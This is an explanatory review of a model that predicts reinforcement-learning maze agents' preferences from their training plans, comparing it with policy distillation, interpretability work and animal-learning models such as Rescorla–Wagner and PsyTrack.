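Some of the diagonal entries are less reliable than others. The full table gives 2.750 for green, 2.767 for circle and 1.449 for hollow diamond, but no agent trained on any of these features. The tests show how training on other features affects these three, which constrains their off-diagonal entries. But no prediction in the data depends on their diagonal entries, such as how quickly an agent would learn to value green from a green goal. Brown and Young describe the hollow diamond as the weakest shape, which may be true, but they would have to train agents on hollow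 diamonds to test it.

Deep learning theorists use a closely related object called the empirical neural tangent kernel. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines it as the table of inner products between a network's gradients on different examples, and explains that it measures how similarly two examples respond to a tiny parameter update. In the latent model, the gradient of an object's value with respect to the latents is $S^T\phi$, so $k(a,b)$ is this kernel with ten latents in place of the network's weights.

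The kernel of a real network changes as the weights change, whereas $S$ is the same in every stage. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that treats the kernel as a model-specific measure of similarity, mostly relies on the weaker assumption that the relative influence of one example on others stays fairly stable during training. Even this assumption could fail in the mazes. If a first stage on red diamonds made the network better at detecting red, the second stage would start with a different similarity table, and a fixed $S$ could only average over the two. One could check this by computing the maze network's kernel before and after the first stage and comparing both with the $SS^T$ inferred from choices.

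### One stage on a red cross

To see what the method predicts, take an agent trained only on red crosses. For simplicity, start all the latents at zero and let the stage converge fully. The similarity of two objects is the sum of four entries in the table, one for each pairing of a feature of the first with a feature of the second:

- Red cross with itself: 4.516 + 8.882 − 0.414 − 0.414 = 12.570
- Blue cross with red cross: −0.477 − 0.125 − 0.414 + 8.882 = 7.866
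- Red diamond with red cross: 4.516 − 0.414 + 0.352 − 0.792 = 3.662

The red cross starts at zero, so its shortfall is the full $1/0.698 = 1.433$. The other two objects receive their shares of it:

$$v_{\text{blue cross}} = 1.433 \times \frac{7.866}{12.570} \approx 0.90, \qquad v_{\text{red diamond}} = 1.433 \times \frac{3.662}{12.570} \approx 0.42$$

The difference is 0.48, so in episodes where the agent reaches the blue cross or the red diamond, it should choose the blue cross $\sigma(0.48) \approx 62\%$ of the time. Across all episodes, the prediction is 49% for the blue cross, 31% for the red diamond and 20% for neither.

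The same arithmetic gives each feature's share of the goal's value. After training on a red cross, cross contributes 0.97 of the 1.43 and red contributes 0.47. After training on a red diamond instead, red contributes 0.80 and diamond 0.63. Red is worth more when paired with a diamond because the diamond is slower to learn than the cross, which matches what Brown and Young saw in the agents trained on these two goals.

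This kind of competition is usually called *gradient starvation*. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) illustrates it with a small network trained to separate two classes of points in a plane. When the researchers shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could barely separate them, the network used the horizontal position and ignored the vertical. Neither longer training nor several standard remedies helped. Once the network could classify the examples with one feature, they produced too little gradient for it to learn the other. By the paper's formal definition, one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the network's final response to the second. The latent model fits this definition, because raising the diagonal entry for cross would increase cross's share of the 1.43 and leave less for red.

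### A red diamond first, then a red cross

Now suppose the agent trains on red diamonds before it trains on red crosses. Two more similarities are needed:

- Red diamond with itself: 4.516 + 3.500 + 0.352 + 0.352 = 8.720
- Blue cross with red diamond: −0.477 + 0.250 − 0.414 − 0.792 = −1.433

The first stage brings the red diamond to 1.433. The red cross, which the agent has not yet seen, rises to $1.433 \times 3.662/8.720 \approx 0.602$ because it is red. The blue cross falls to $1.433 \times (-1.433)/8.720 \approx -0.235$.

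The second stage therefore starts with a shortfall of only $1.433 - 0.602 = 0.831$ for the red cross. The blue cross receives its usual share of the gain:

$$v_{\text{blue cross}} = -0.235 + 0.831 \times \frac{7.866}{12.570} \approx 0.28$$

So the value of the blue cross ends at 0.28, compared with 0.90 when the agent trained on red crosses alone. Both agents had the same second-stage training, and the red cross has a value of 1.43 for each.

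About 0.38 of the drop comes from the smaller shortfall, since the agent already partly preferred the red cross for its colour and so had less to learn about its shape. The other 0.24 comes from the first stage, which pushes the blue cross below zero through the negative entries that link red and diamond with blue and cross. Inhibition in the latent model therefore comes partly from blocked learning and partly from feature confusion.

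The cross feature ends at only 0.36, compared with 0.97 in the agent trained on red crosses alone. The red feature ends at 1.07, compared with 0.47 in that agent. Brown and Young found the same pattern in the real agents.

Two more pipelines help separate the causes. One replaces the red diamond with a black one, so the two goals no longer share a feature. The other keeps the original goals and reverses their order.

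| Value of | Red cross only | Red diamond, then red cross | Black diamond, then red cross | Red cross, then red diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.86 |
| Blue cross | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Red diamond | 0.42 | 1.67 | 1.53 | 1.43 |

After a black diamond, the blue cross reaches 0.90, as if there had been no first stage, so its suppression by earlier training depends on the first goal being red. Reversing the order of the stages gives 0.73 instead of 0.28, because the agent learns about crosses before it has a preference for red to rely on.

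If training kept alternating between red diamonds and red crosses, the order would gradually stop mattering. Evron and colleagues proved that repeated projections of this kind converge to the smallest $w$ that satisfies both goals. With the published table, that $w$ puts the blue cross at 0.40. The large order effect comes from visiting each goal only once and training on it until there is nothing left to learn.

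The table also gives predicted values for an agent that trains on red diamonds and then on red crosses. It values the red diamond at 1.67 and the red cross at 1.43, so it should choose the diamond 56% of the time, even though crosses were its most recent goal. The second stage raises the value of red, which both objects share, and does nothing to offset that increase for the diamond.

### How much the simplifications matter

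Assuming full convergence makes little difference here. The method takes 100 steps, and the value of the red cross settles within about five if each step adds the whole gradient, as in the published pseudocode.

The starting latents matter much more. Brown and Young's fitted value for $w_0$ is −0.372, which they interpret as a slight tendency not to pursue any goal before training. Multiplying it through $S$ gives starting values of −1.38 for the red cross, −1.19 for the blue cross and −1.76 for the red diamond. An agent trained only on red crosses then ends with the blue cross at 0.57 and the red diamond at −0.94, and should pick the blue cross 82% of the time instead of 62%. Training on red diamonds first brings the blue cross down to −0.79.

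Every effect has the same direction as before, and the inhibition is about twice as large. But the zero-start figures are only useful for following the mechanism and would be poor predictions for a real agent.

### What a distractor changes

With a distractor $d$ in the maze, the simulated agent can reach the goal, reach the distractor or reach neither. Let $p_g$, $p_d$ and $p_0$ be the chances of these outcomes. The objective is the same as before, with $p_g$ in place of $p$, but the gradient has an extra term:

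$$\nabla_w J = \left(1 + \tau\log\frac{1-p_g}{p_g}\right) p_g \left[(1-p_g)\,S^T\phi_g - p_d\,S^T\phi_d\right]$$

Training moves the latents towards the goal's features and away from the distractor's. The latents move away from the distractor's features faster when the agent often picks the distractor.

Suppose the goal is a red cross, the distractor is a red diamond, and all values start at zero, so each outcome has a chance of one third. In the square brackets, cross then has a weight of 2/3 and diamond has a weight of −1/3. Red belongs to both objects, so its weight is the sum of these, 1/3. Without a distractor, red and cross would have equal weights. A distractor in the goal's colour therefore shifts learning from colour to shape, which is what we'd want when training an agent to learn about crosses. Red still gains some value, because heading for red objects is better than reaching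 nothing.

The simple projection formula no longer applies. Training still stops when the agent reaches the goal 81% of the time, but the goal's value at that point depends on the distractor's:

$$v_g = \frac{1}{\tau} + \log\left(1 + e^{v_d}\right)$$

The goal's value must be about 2.13 if the distractor's value is zero, and higher if the distractor's value is positive. The settings of $w$ that satisfy this condition form a curved surface, and the latents can approach it along a curved path. Brown and Young simulate the steps in this case, as they do in all their fits, and use the projection formula only to explain the method.

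### What happens within a stage

The simulation produces a value for every object at each of its 100 steps, but Brown and Young compared these values with real agents only at the end of training. For one-stage agents this was the end of the first stage, and for two-stage agents it was the end of the second. The paper also plots some agents' reward over the course of training. It does not report the preferences of agents saved partway through a stage, so the evidence does not show whether the simulation predicts how preferences change within a stage.

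The path would be worth testing because the latent model makes a strict prediction about it. In a stage without a distractor, every update points in the same direction, so when an agent trains on red crosses, cross should gain about 2.1 times as much value as red at every step. A real network might well learn to recognise the shape before the colour and still finish with the same preferences. Testing this would require saving checkpoints during a stage and running each one through the two-object mazes.

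## How much accuracy a small summary gives up

Latent policy gradients describes 298 agents with 57 fitted numbers, so it has to leave something out. The fidelity of a summary is how closely its predictions match the behaviour of the full policy. Fidelity doesn't depend on how well the agent performs, so a summary of a clumsy agent has high fidelity if it correctly predicts the agent's mistakes.

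### Measuring fidelity

Take an agent that plays 100 episodes with a red cross and a blue ring. It reaches the cross 60 times, the ring 20 times and neither 20 times. Here are three made-up predictions for it:

| Prediction | Cross | Ring | Neither | KL divergence | Total variation | Right favourite? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.028 | 0.10 | Yes |
| Overconfident | 90% | 5% | 5% | 0.311 | 0.30 | Yes |
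| Mistaken | 35% | 40% | 25% | 0.140 | 0.25 | No |

Directional accuracy is the share of pairs for which a summary correctly predicts which object the agent prefers. Total variation distance is the share of episodes that a prediction assigns to the wrong outcome, calculated as half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and observed rates. The cautious prediction assigns to the ring 10 episodes in 100 that ended at the cross, so its distance is 0.10.

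Brown and Young fit their model by minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D(\hat p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k \hat p_k \log\frac{\hat p_k}{q_k}$$

Here $\hat p_k$ is the observed rate of outcome $k$ and $q_k$ is the predicted rate. The KL divergence is large when the summary gives a very low probability to an outcome that happens often. The overconfident prediction correctly gives the most common outcome the highest probability, but its KL divergence is the worst in the table, behind even the mistaken prediction, because it gives only 5% to each of two outcomes that happen 20% of the time.

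### Where the maze model loses accuracy

These are the average KL divergences over all agents and all pairs of test objects:

| Summary | Fitted numbers | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 0 | 0.3679 |
| Latent policy gradients | 57 | 0.1513 |
| Separate feature values for each agent | 2,980 | 0.1247 |
| Separate object scores for each agent | 7,152 | 0.0921 |

Latent policy gradients has a 59% lower loss than uniform guessing, which gives each of the three outcomes a probability of one third. By total variation, it puts about 20 episodes in 100 in the wrong outcome, compared with 37 for guessing.

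The last two summaries ignore the training plan and fit values directly to each agent's test results. With 24 object values per agent, the lowest loss the choice rule allows is 0.0921. With ten feature values per agent, each object's value must also be the sum of a colour value and a shape value, which raises the lowest possible loss to 0.1247. Latent policy gradients assumes both the choice rule and this sum, so it could not get below 0.1247 on these data even with a perfect theory of training.

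We can therefore split its loss of 0.1513 into three parts. The largest, 0.0921, remains even when every agent has its own score for every object. About 0.01 of this is sampling noise, since observed rates over 100 episodes per pair would differ by chance even from an agent's exact probabilities. The rest of the 0.0921 comes from the choice rule, which gives an object the same score whatever else is in the maze. Replacing the separate object scores with sums of feature values adds 0.0326 to the loss, and predicting those values from the training plan instead of measuring them adds another 0.0266.

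So the simulation of training is the smallest source of error, and some of that error may come from differences between random seeds, which no method could predict from the training plan. A better choice rule, such as one that allows for agents getting stuck in some mazes, could reduce the total error more than a better simulation could.

### Predicting agents that nobody has measured

Latent policy gradients needs only the training plan, so Brown and Young could test it on pipelines left out of the fitting. When they held out a quarter of the pipelines at a time, the loss rose only from 0.1513 to 0.1532. With 57 numbers and about 82,000 comparisons, the method cannot overfit much.

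The held-out pipelines were still much like the others, with the same goals in different combinations. Two harder tests used new kinds of pipeline. In one, Brown and Young fitted the model to one-stage agents and predicted two-stage agents. In the other, they fitted it to agents trained without distractors and predicted agents trained with them. They also ran four rival versions of the model:

| Version | All agents | Held-out pipelines | One stage → two stages | No distractors → distractors |
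|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.1513 | 0.1532 | 0.1851 | 0.1535 |
| Order of stages ignored | 0.1534 | 0.1554 | 0.2018 | 0.1577 |
| Feature combinations added | 0.1605 | 0.1637 | 0.2009 | 0.1653 |
| No feature confusion | 0.1765 | 0.1786 | 0.2069 | 0.1762 |
| Last stage only | 0.2041 | 0.2073 | 0.2644 | 0.1900 |
| Uniform guessing | 0.3679 | 0.3679 | 0.3776 | 0.3656 |

The step from one stage to two is harder than the distractor test: Latent policy gradients reduces the loss by 51% relative to guessing on the former and 58% on the latter. But the distractor test does little to separate good models from mediocre ones. Although the model had to predict the effect of a distractor from its formula alone, most of the rivals also did about as well on this test as they did when fitted to all the agents.

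The version without feature confusion has only 12 fitted numbers and still cuts the loss from guessing by about half. The version with feature combinations has 67 and also leaves out feature confusion, but it allows a red cross to be worth more or less than red plus cross. It is more accurate than the 12-number version and less accurate than the full model, so feature combinations and feature confusion both seem to help. Brown and Young did not try the two together, which would take a saliency matrix with 2,145 entries.

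Directional accuracy, the share of pairs in which a method picks the right favourite, is 79.03% for latent policy gradients and 89.73% for scores fitted to each agent's own choices. Both figures are for choices between two objects, after dropping the episodes in which the agent reached neither. Brown and Young report 87.71% for latent policy gradients, but that figure comes from a different calculation and is not directly comparable with the 89.73%.

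Dropping those episodes can't change which object the model predicts as the favourite, so the lower figure must come from counting different pairs. Both calculations leave out near-ties, where the rates differ by less than 10 percentage points. If an agent reaches the cross three times in 100 and the ring once, the rates differ by 2 points, so the pair presumably isn't counted. After rescaling, the rates are 75% and 25%, so it is counted. The fairer comparison is therefore 79% against 90%, which means accuracy is substantially lower when the agent hasn't been measured.

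### Memory matters more than order

The version that simulates only the last stage has a loss of 0.2041, so an agent's earlier training clearly affects what it pursues. The version that trains on both goals at once, instead of in order, has a loss of 0.1534. That is 0.0021 worse than the full model, which is less than the cross-validation standard errors of about 0.003.

This is surprising because Brown and Young found order effects in the agents themselves. Order matters mainly when two different goals share a feature, which partly explains the result. Only 40 of the 108 agents trained without distractors have such goals, by a count of the possible goals. Brown and Young also say their model may not fully capture the effects of order.

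The one-stage fit gives a cleaner comparison. With only one stage, the full model, the version without order and the version without memory are identical, so they should end up with the same fitted parameters and differ only in how they treat the second stage. Simulating the stages in order gives a loss of 0.1851, training on both goals at once gives 0.2018, and ignoring the first stage gives 0.2644. Leaving out order raises the loss by about 0.017 here, eight times as much as in the full fit, probably because the version without order can't adjust its other parameters to compensate.

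Brown and Young present latent policy gradients as a way to predict how preferences form. Their evidence that early training has a lasting effect is strong, but their evidence that the simulated sequence matches the real one is weaker, since a model with no sequence fits almost as well overall. A more demanding test would use only pipelines whose goals share a feature, and only pairs of objects for which the two training orders lead to different predictions. For agents trained on red diamonds and red crosses, pairs that include the blue cross would be good candidates.

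### Why the loss levels off at eight latents

Brown and Young also varied the number of latents from 1 to 32. The loss fell up to eight latents and then levelled off. They suggest that the agents' preferences have a moderate number of underlying dimensions.

A simpler explanation for the levelling off is that a ninth latent cannot improve the predictions in this experiment. Simulated training moves the latents only in directions set by the objects in the training mazes. Those objects, including distractors, have four colours and four shapes. Their feature lists span seven dimensions rather than eight, because a red cross and a blue ring together have the same features as a red ring and a blue cross. The latents' starting point adds an eighth dimension. The latents of every simulated agent therefore stay within the same eight-dimensional space, so eight latents can reproduce any prediction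 that 10 or 32 could make.

The loss falls as the number of dimensions rises to eight, which suggests that the model uses all the dimensions it has. But the sweep can't show how many dimensions it would take to describe agents trained on more varied objects. With more colours and shapes in training, the loss would probably level off at a higher number of dimensions.

### Turning policies into trees and programs

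The maze summary predicts which object an agent will reach but not the route, which is one reason it can be so short. Policy distillation is more ambitious because it trains a small, readable policy to copy a network's action in every situation.

In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) produced about 40,000 such copies. These were linear rules, decision trees, oblique trees (which compare weighted sums of inputs at each branch) and very small neural networks. Their better methods let the copy act, recorded what the original network would have done in each situation the copy reached, and refitted the copy to the enlarged data. Fitting the copy only to situations the network itself reached worked less well, probably because a copy's mistakes lead it to situations the network never reaches.

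To measure interpretability without human subjects, Kohler and colleagues rewrote each policy as a plain Python program with every operation written out. To estimate the effort of working out one decision by hand, they timed how long the program takes to choose an action. To estimate the effort of reading the whole program, they measured its size in bytes. The two measures can rank policies differently. A large tree is quick to use because each decision follows a single branch, but it can take longer to read than a small neural network.

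No type of policy was best on every task. A tree gave the best balance of reward and interpretability in the video game Pong. A small neural network did so in LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, and there the policy could become more interpretable up to a point without losing reward. None of the copies solved Seaquest, a game where describing a situation takes 180 numbers, compared with 20 for Pong. These Atari policies take lists of object properties as input rather than pixels, so someone had already done part of the interpretation. The maze model has the same advantage, since Brown and Young supply the colours and shapes.

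"Solved" can also hide a large loss. Kohler and colleagues count HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, as solved at a reward of 3,000. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, distilled a HalfCheetah network that scored 8,898 into a tree that scored 5,023. They allowed up to 1,024 leaves, or end points, per tree:

| Task | Network's reward | Tree's reward |
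|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 488 |
| MountainCar | −101 | −102 |
| LunarLander | 149 | 233 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d | 3,917 | 1,815 |

Ringer and Tokic then pruned the trees. Reward usually fell slowly at first and then sharply past a certain point. But in LunarLander with continuous controls, the tree scored 237 with 1,024 leaves, 138 with 116 and 206 with 32. Scores varied a lot between episodes, so some of the difference may be noise, but the number of leaves is still a poor guide to how well a tree will play.

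### Agreement is not the same as performance

A copy can earn a high reward without behaving like the original. In LunarLander, the tree outscored its network by 84 points, so the two must have behaved differently. The usual measure of fidelity for distilled policies is the share of held-out situations in which the copy and the network choose the same action. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) defines it this way.

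A larger copy of a policy doesn't always match the original more often. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) used decision trees to copy a network that reconfigures a power grid. A single tree with 100 leaves matched the network's top choice in 78.3% of situations, and its choice was among the network's top three in 99.9%. A forest of 100 trees, with 190,628 nodes in total, matched the top choice in only 63.3%.

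Agreement also doesn't guarantee good play. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), a simple copy of one MsPacman agent had a fidelity of 82.9% but played badly. In RoadRunner, a tree agreed with its network only 54.7% of the time but outscored it. Counting matching actions gives every situation equal weight, even though some matter more than others. One wrong turn near a ghost can end a game, while in many other situations several actions are equally good.

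Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found a similar gap outside reinforcement learning. A linear copy of a neural network explained 92% of the variation in the network's predictions of medical insurance costs, but only 67% of the variation in the costs themselves. A linear model trained directly on the data explained 78% of the variation in costs, so it is the better choice for predicting them, while the copy is better for predicting the network's output. Brown and Young also want to capture what a network does, so they need a summary that is faithful to the agent's behaviour, even behaviour that earns no reward.

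### Does interpretability have to cost accuracy?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has long argued that interpretability doesn't require giving up accuracy. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) say the choice between the two is generally a false dichotomy. They also argue that people can find and fix errors more easily in a model they understand, which makes it more accurate in the end.

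*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) explains why simple models often do well. When outcomes are noisy, many different models predict about equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. If the set of good models is large, it probably includes some simple ones, since simple functions can approximate complicated ones. For example, when Rudin's team predicted manhole fires in New York, no complex method beat logistic regression.

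Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022) prove in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes* that a shallow decision tree can always represent an optimal policy for a maze. For two-dimensional mazes, they extend the edges of the rectangular obstacles into a grid of lines and show that some shortest path runs between the points where the lines cross. The tree only has to locate the agent in the grid and direct it to the best nearby crossing, so its depth grows with the logarithm of the number of obstacles.

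A shallow tree can still be large. With ten obstacles, finding the right region takes only about ten comparisons, but the tree may have to cover 484 regions. Kohler and colleagues object that the proof doesn't show that such trees are interpretable. Each tree also fits one known maze and takes the agent's coordinates as input, whereas Brown and Young's agents face a new maze in every episode and see only pixels.

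Rudin accepts that images and language are different, because their labels contain little noise and very complex networks do best. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, challenge that exception for language. They trained language models that pass much of their computation through named concepts, and found that this carried a small penalty that did not grow with scale. Their model with 8 billion parameters came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. But the model uses a library of more than 33,000 concepts, so it is not a small summary. For very small models, Rudin and colleagues themselves say there is almost always a trade-off between accuracy and size.

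Rudin's argument is also about finding a good model for a task, and it doesn't apply to describing an agent that already exists. The Rashomon effect makes describing an existing agent harder. In CoinRun, for example, "fetch the coin" is a simple, accurate policy for the task but a wrong description of the trained agent.

### When a simplified model meets new situations

A summary can also match an agent closely in familiar situations but fail in new ones, where people most need it. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using small language models trained to match brackets. They simplified one step of each model's computation by reducing 32-dimensional vectors to as few as four dimensions. On familiar arrangements of brackets, the simplified models made nearly all the same predictions as the originals.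 On new arrangements, they often disagreed with the originals, which were still almost perfectly accurate.

A simplified model can also do better than the original. When Friedman and colleagues instead forced the model to attend to a single earlier bracket at a time, the simplified version was slightly more accurate than the original on brackets nested more deeply than any in training. Anyone who judged the original by the simplified version would have overestimated its accuracy on those brackets.

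Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in models trained on Java code. The simplified versions matched the original models less closely on other programming languages than on Java. The gap was largest for tasks that need precision, such as repeating a name from earlier in the code. For one component, agreement on repeated names fell from 75% in Java to as low as 61% in the other languages. There was no clear gap for Java code with deeper nesting, so unfamiliar code doesn't always widen the gap. The models were small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time.

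Their explanation is that simplification keeps the strongest features, and weaker ones may matter more in new situations. For example, in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), a network limited to the two strongest components of its internal representation still identified an easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on a hard feature stayed at chance until the researchers kept at least four components.

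Sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's activity as a combination of a few learned features, have the same weakness. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim et al., 2026) shows that unfamiliar text changes which directions a language model uses internally, so features learned from familiar text no longer line up with them. Rotating and refitting the features largely corrects this in seconds. The correction needs about 2,000 samples of the model's activity on the new kind of text, so it can't help predict how a model will respond to text it has never seen.

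The maze model avoids the simplest version of this problem because Brown and Young fitted it to behaviour in unfamiliar mazes rather than in training. But every test maze had two objects. The transfer tests changed how the agents were trained but not the type of test, so they don't show whether the summary would hold up in a new kind of situation. Mazes with three objects would be an easy next step because the choice rule already gives predictions for them without any new fitted numbers. They would also test that rule, which is the assumption that accounts for most of the loss.

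## Earlier models of changing values in animal learning

Brown and Young took part of the idea for latent policy gradients from a 1972 model of animal learning by the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner. Rescorla and Wagner wanted to explain how animals learn which signals predict food or a shock, and they gave each signal one number that changes as the animal learns. Neuroscientists have since built models that estimate such numbers from an animal's choices. Most of these models describe an animal that someone has already observed, while latent policy gradients predicts an agent's preferences from its training plan.

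### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

Suppose a light comes on shortly before a rat gets food. The Rescorla–Wagner rule gives each cue $i$ an associative strength $V_i$, which represents how strongly the rat expects food because of that cue. After each trial, the strength of every cue that was present changes by

$$\Delta V_i = \alpha_i\,\beta\,(\lambda - V_{\text{total}})$$

Here $V_{\text{total}}$ is the summed strength of all the cues present, and $\lambda$ is the highest total that the food can support. The term in brackets is the prediction error, or how surprising the food was. The salience $\alpha_i$ depends on the cue, and the learning rate $\beta$ depends on the food. Absent cues keep their old strength.

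Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and $\alpha_i\beta$ is 0.3 for both a light and a tone. If the light comes on alone before food, its strength rises from 0 to 0.30 on the first trial, then to 0.51 and 0.66, and reaches 0.97 after ten trials. If the tone is then added for ten more trials, the two cues share a remaining error of only 0.03, because the light already predicts the food almost perfectly. When rats get the light and tone together from the start, the cues share the full error of 1.

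| Training | Light | Tone |
|---|---|---|
| Light alone, 10 trials | 0.97 | 0 |
| Light alone, 10 trials, then both, 10 trials | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Both, 10 trials | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Both groups of rats heard the tone before food ten times, but only the group without earlier training learned to expect food after it. The psychologist Leon Kamin had found this effect, called blocking, in experiments before the rule existed.

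Cues also compete when they are trained together from the start. If $\alpha_i\beta$ is 0.4 for a bright light and 0.1 for a faint tone, the light ends at 0.8 and the tone at 0.2, even though the tone would have reached 1 if trained alone. Psychologists call this overshadowing.

### The same rule in the maze model

To compare the two methods, write latent policy gradients in terms of feature values. Let $f = Sw$ be the list of ten feature values and $\eta$ the step size. In a stage without a distractor, one step changes them by

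$$\Delta f = \eta\,\tau\,p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{\tau} - v\right) SS^T\phi$$

| Rescorla–Wagner | Latent policy gradients |
|---|---|
| Strength of a cue, $V_i$ | Value of a feature, $f_i$ |
| Summed strength of the cues present | Value of the goal, $v$ |
| Highest total the food can support, $\lambda$ | Target value, $1/\tau \approx 1.43$ |
| Salience of a cue, $\alpha_i$ | Diagonal entry of $SS^T$ |
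| Learning rate, $\beta$ | $\eta\,\tau\,p(1-p)$, which changes during training |
| No counterpart | Off-diagonal entries of $SS^T$ |

The learning rate changes with the factor $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when the simulated agent reaches its goal half the time and about 0.16 when it reaches the goal 81% of the time. This drop slows the later steps but does not change where learning ends.

The off-diagonal entries matter more because they allow training on crosses to lower the value a maze agent gives to diamonds. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a cue that is absent from a trial can't gain or lose strength. Without these entries, and without a distractor, each stage of latent policy gradients ends exactly where the Rescorla–Wagner rule would if it ran to convergence. The version without feature confusion still did much better than guessing, so much of the method's accuracy seems to come from what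 it shares with the older rule.

Brown and Young note that their method predicts both blocking and overshadowing. The cross overshadows red because it is more salient, and training on red diamonds partly blocks later learning about crosses. The blocking is weaker than in the rats because every object in the mazes has both a colour and a shape. No agent can train on red alone, so some of the first goal's value always goes to its shape. In the earlier worked example, the red cross began its stage at 0.60 out of 1.43, while the light began the second phase at 0.97 out of 1.

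The comparison also explains why old values last. When a light keeps coming on without food, $\lambda$ is zero and the error is negative, so a rat stops expecting food from the light. This process, which psychologists call extinction, does not occur in maze agents trained without distractors.

### Cues or whole patterns

Both rules add up the values of separate features. In configural theories, the best known of which is John Pearce's 1987 model, the animal instead learns about the combination of features as a whole. It then applies what it has learned to other combinations according to how similar they are to the original.

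The two approaches differ when a rat gets food after a light or a tone alone, but nothing after the two together. Rats can learn this pattern. A configural theory can describe what they learn because it gives the pair its own strength, but a sum can't, because the light and the tone would each need a high strength while their total would have to be near zero. The equivalent in the mazes would be an agent that seeks red rings and blue crosses but avoids red crosses.

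Brown and Young say that configural theory differs from their choice of formula but doesn't conflict with the idea behind it. This seems right, because latent policy gradients can also be written as learning about whole objects, in which training on one object raises the value of another in proportion to their similarity. The model is additive because this similarity is a sum over pairs of features. A similarity measure that also included "red cross" as a unit would bring the model closer to Pearce's theory. Their version with feature combinations does this in part, and its gain in accuracy suggests that the maze agents may be slightly configural too.

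### Decision weights that drift

The Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts how an animal's behavior will change as it learns. *Extracting the dynamics of behavior in sensory decision-making experiments* (Roy, Bak and colleagues, 2020) presents PsyTrack, a method for measuring how the behavior actually changes without assuming any learning rule.

Its data are the stimuli and the animal's choice on every trial. The latent variables are the weights that the animal gives to each input, such as the contrast of a pattern on the left or right of a screen, a general bias towards one side, or its own previous choice. If $x_t$ lists the inputs on trial $t$ and $w_t$ the weights, then

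$$P(\text{right}) = \sigma(x_t \cdot w_t), \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t + \text{noise}$$

The first equation is nearly the same as the maze agents' choice rule. In the second, each weight drifts at random, with a typical step size $\sigma_k$ for weight $k$ and a separate, often larger, step size between daily sessions.

With three weights and 5,000 trials, there are 15,000 unknowns and only 5,000 left-or-right choices. The weights can still be estimated because they can't move far in one trial, so nearby choices help to determine each value. PsyTrack first finds the step sizes that make the observed choices most probable, averaging over all possible paths of the weights. It then finds the most probable path given those step sizes.

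Roy and colleagues applied it to mice from the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration that trains mice on one standard task in many laboratories. A striped pattern appears on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse earns water by turning a wheel to report the side. One mouse performed at chance for its first nine sessions. During that time, its weights for left and right patterns rose and fell together, which means that the mouse kept changing which side it favoured regardless of the pattern. A plot of its accuracy would not show this. The two weights separated at the start of the tenth session, and accuracy reached roughly 80% by the sixteenth.

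The task later alternated between blocks of trials with 80% of the patterns on the left and blocks with 80% on the right. After several weeks, the mouse's bias weight rose and fell with the blocks. Roy and colleagues calculated that the best possible bias, set with knowledge of the exact switching times, would have raised the mouse's expected accuracy only from 86.1% to 89.3%.

In some of these blocks, the bias seems to start changing just before the block ends, as though the mouse anticipated the switch. Roy and colleagues attribute this largely to smoothing. PsyTrack estimates each weight from the choices on both sides of it, so a change after the switch affects the estimates before it. They offer an adjustment that removes the problem, but anyone who plots latents over training to find when something changed could also date the change too early.

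They also tracked 19 rats trained to judge which of two tones, separated by a delay, was louder. Early in training, the rats relied heavily on the previous trial, which was irrelevant. In every rat, the weight on the later tone then grew before the weight on the earlier one. The later tone was the more salient feature, in the maze model's terms, because it came immediately before the choice and the rats could more easily connect it with the reward.

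### Strategies that switch

A trained mouse still makes mistakes on easy trials. The traditional explanation is that the mouse sometimes lapses and ignores the stimulus, with the same probability on every trial regardless of earlier lapses. Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making*, found that the mistakes come in runs.

In this model, the mouse has a small set of strategies, each with its own fixed weights. The latent variable is the strategy the mouse is using on each trial. A table gives the probabilities that the mouse will stay with its strategy or switch to another, which depend only on the current strategy. This is a hidden Markov model, and because each strategy is a generalised linear model of the choices, the combination is called a GLM-HMM. The fitting procedure estimates how probable each strategy was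 on every trial, then adjusts the weights and switching probabilities to suit those estimates, and repeats until neither changes much.

Ashwood, Roy and colleagues fitted it to 37 mice that had already learned the wheel task, with at least 3,000 trials each. They used only the first 90 trials of each session, when the pattern was equally likely to appear on either side. Three strategies described the mice well. In one, called "engaged", the mouse relied on the pattern; in the other two, it mostly favoured the left or the right. One mouse with an overall accuracy of 80% was right 90% of the time when engaged and about 60% of the time otherwise. The typical mouse was engaged on 69% of trials, for about 24 trials at a stretch.

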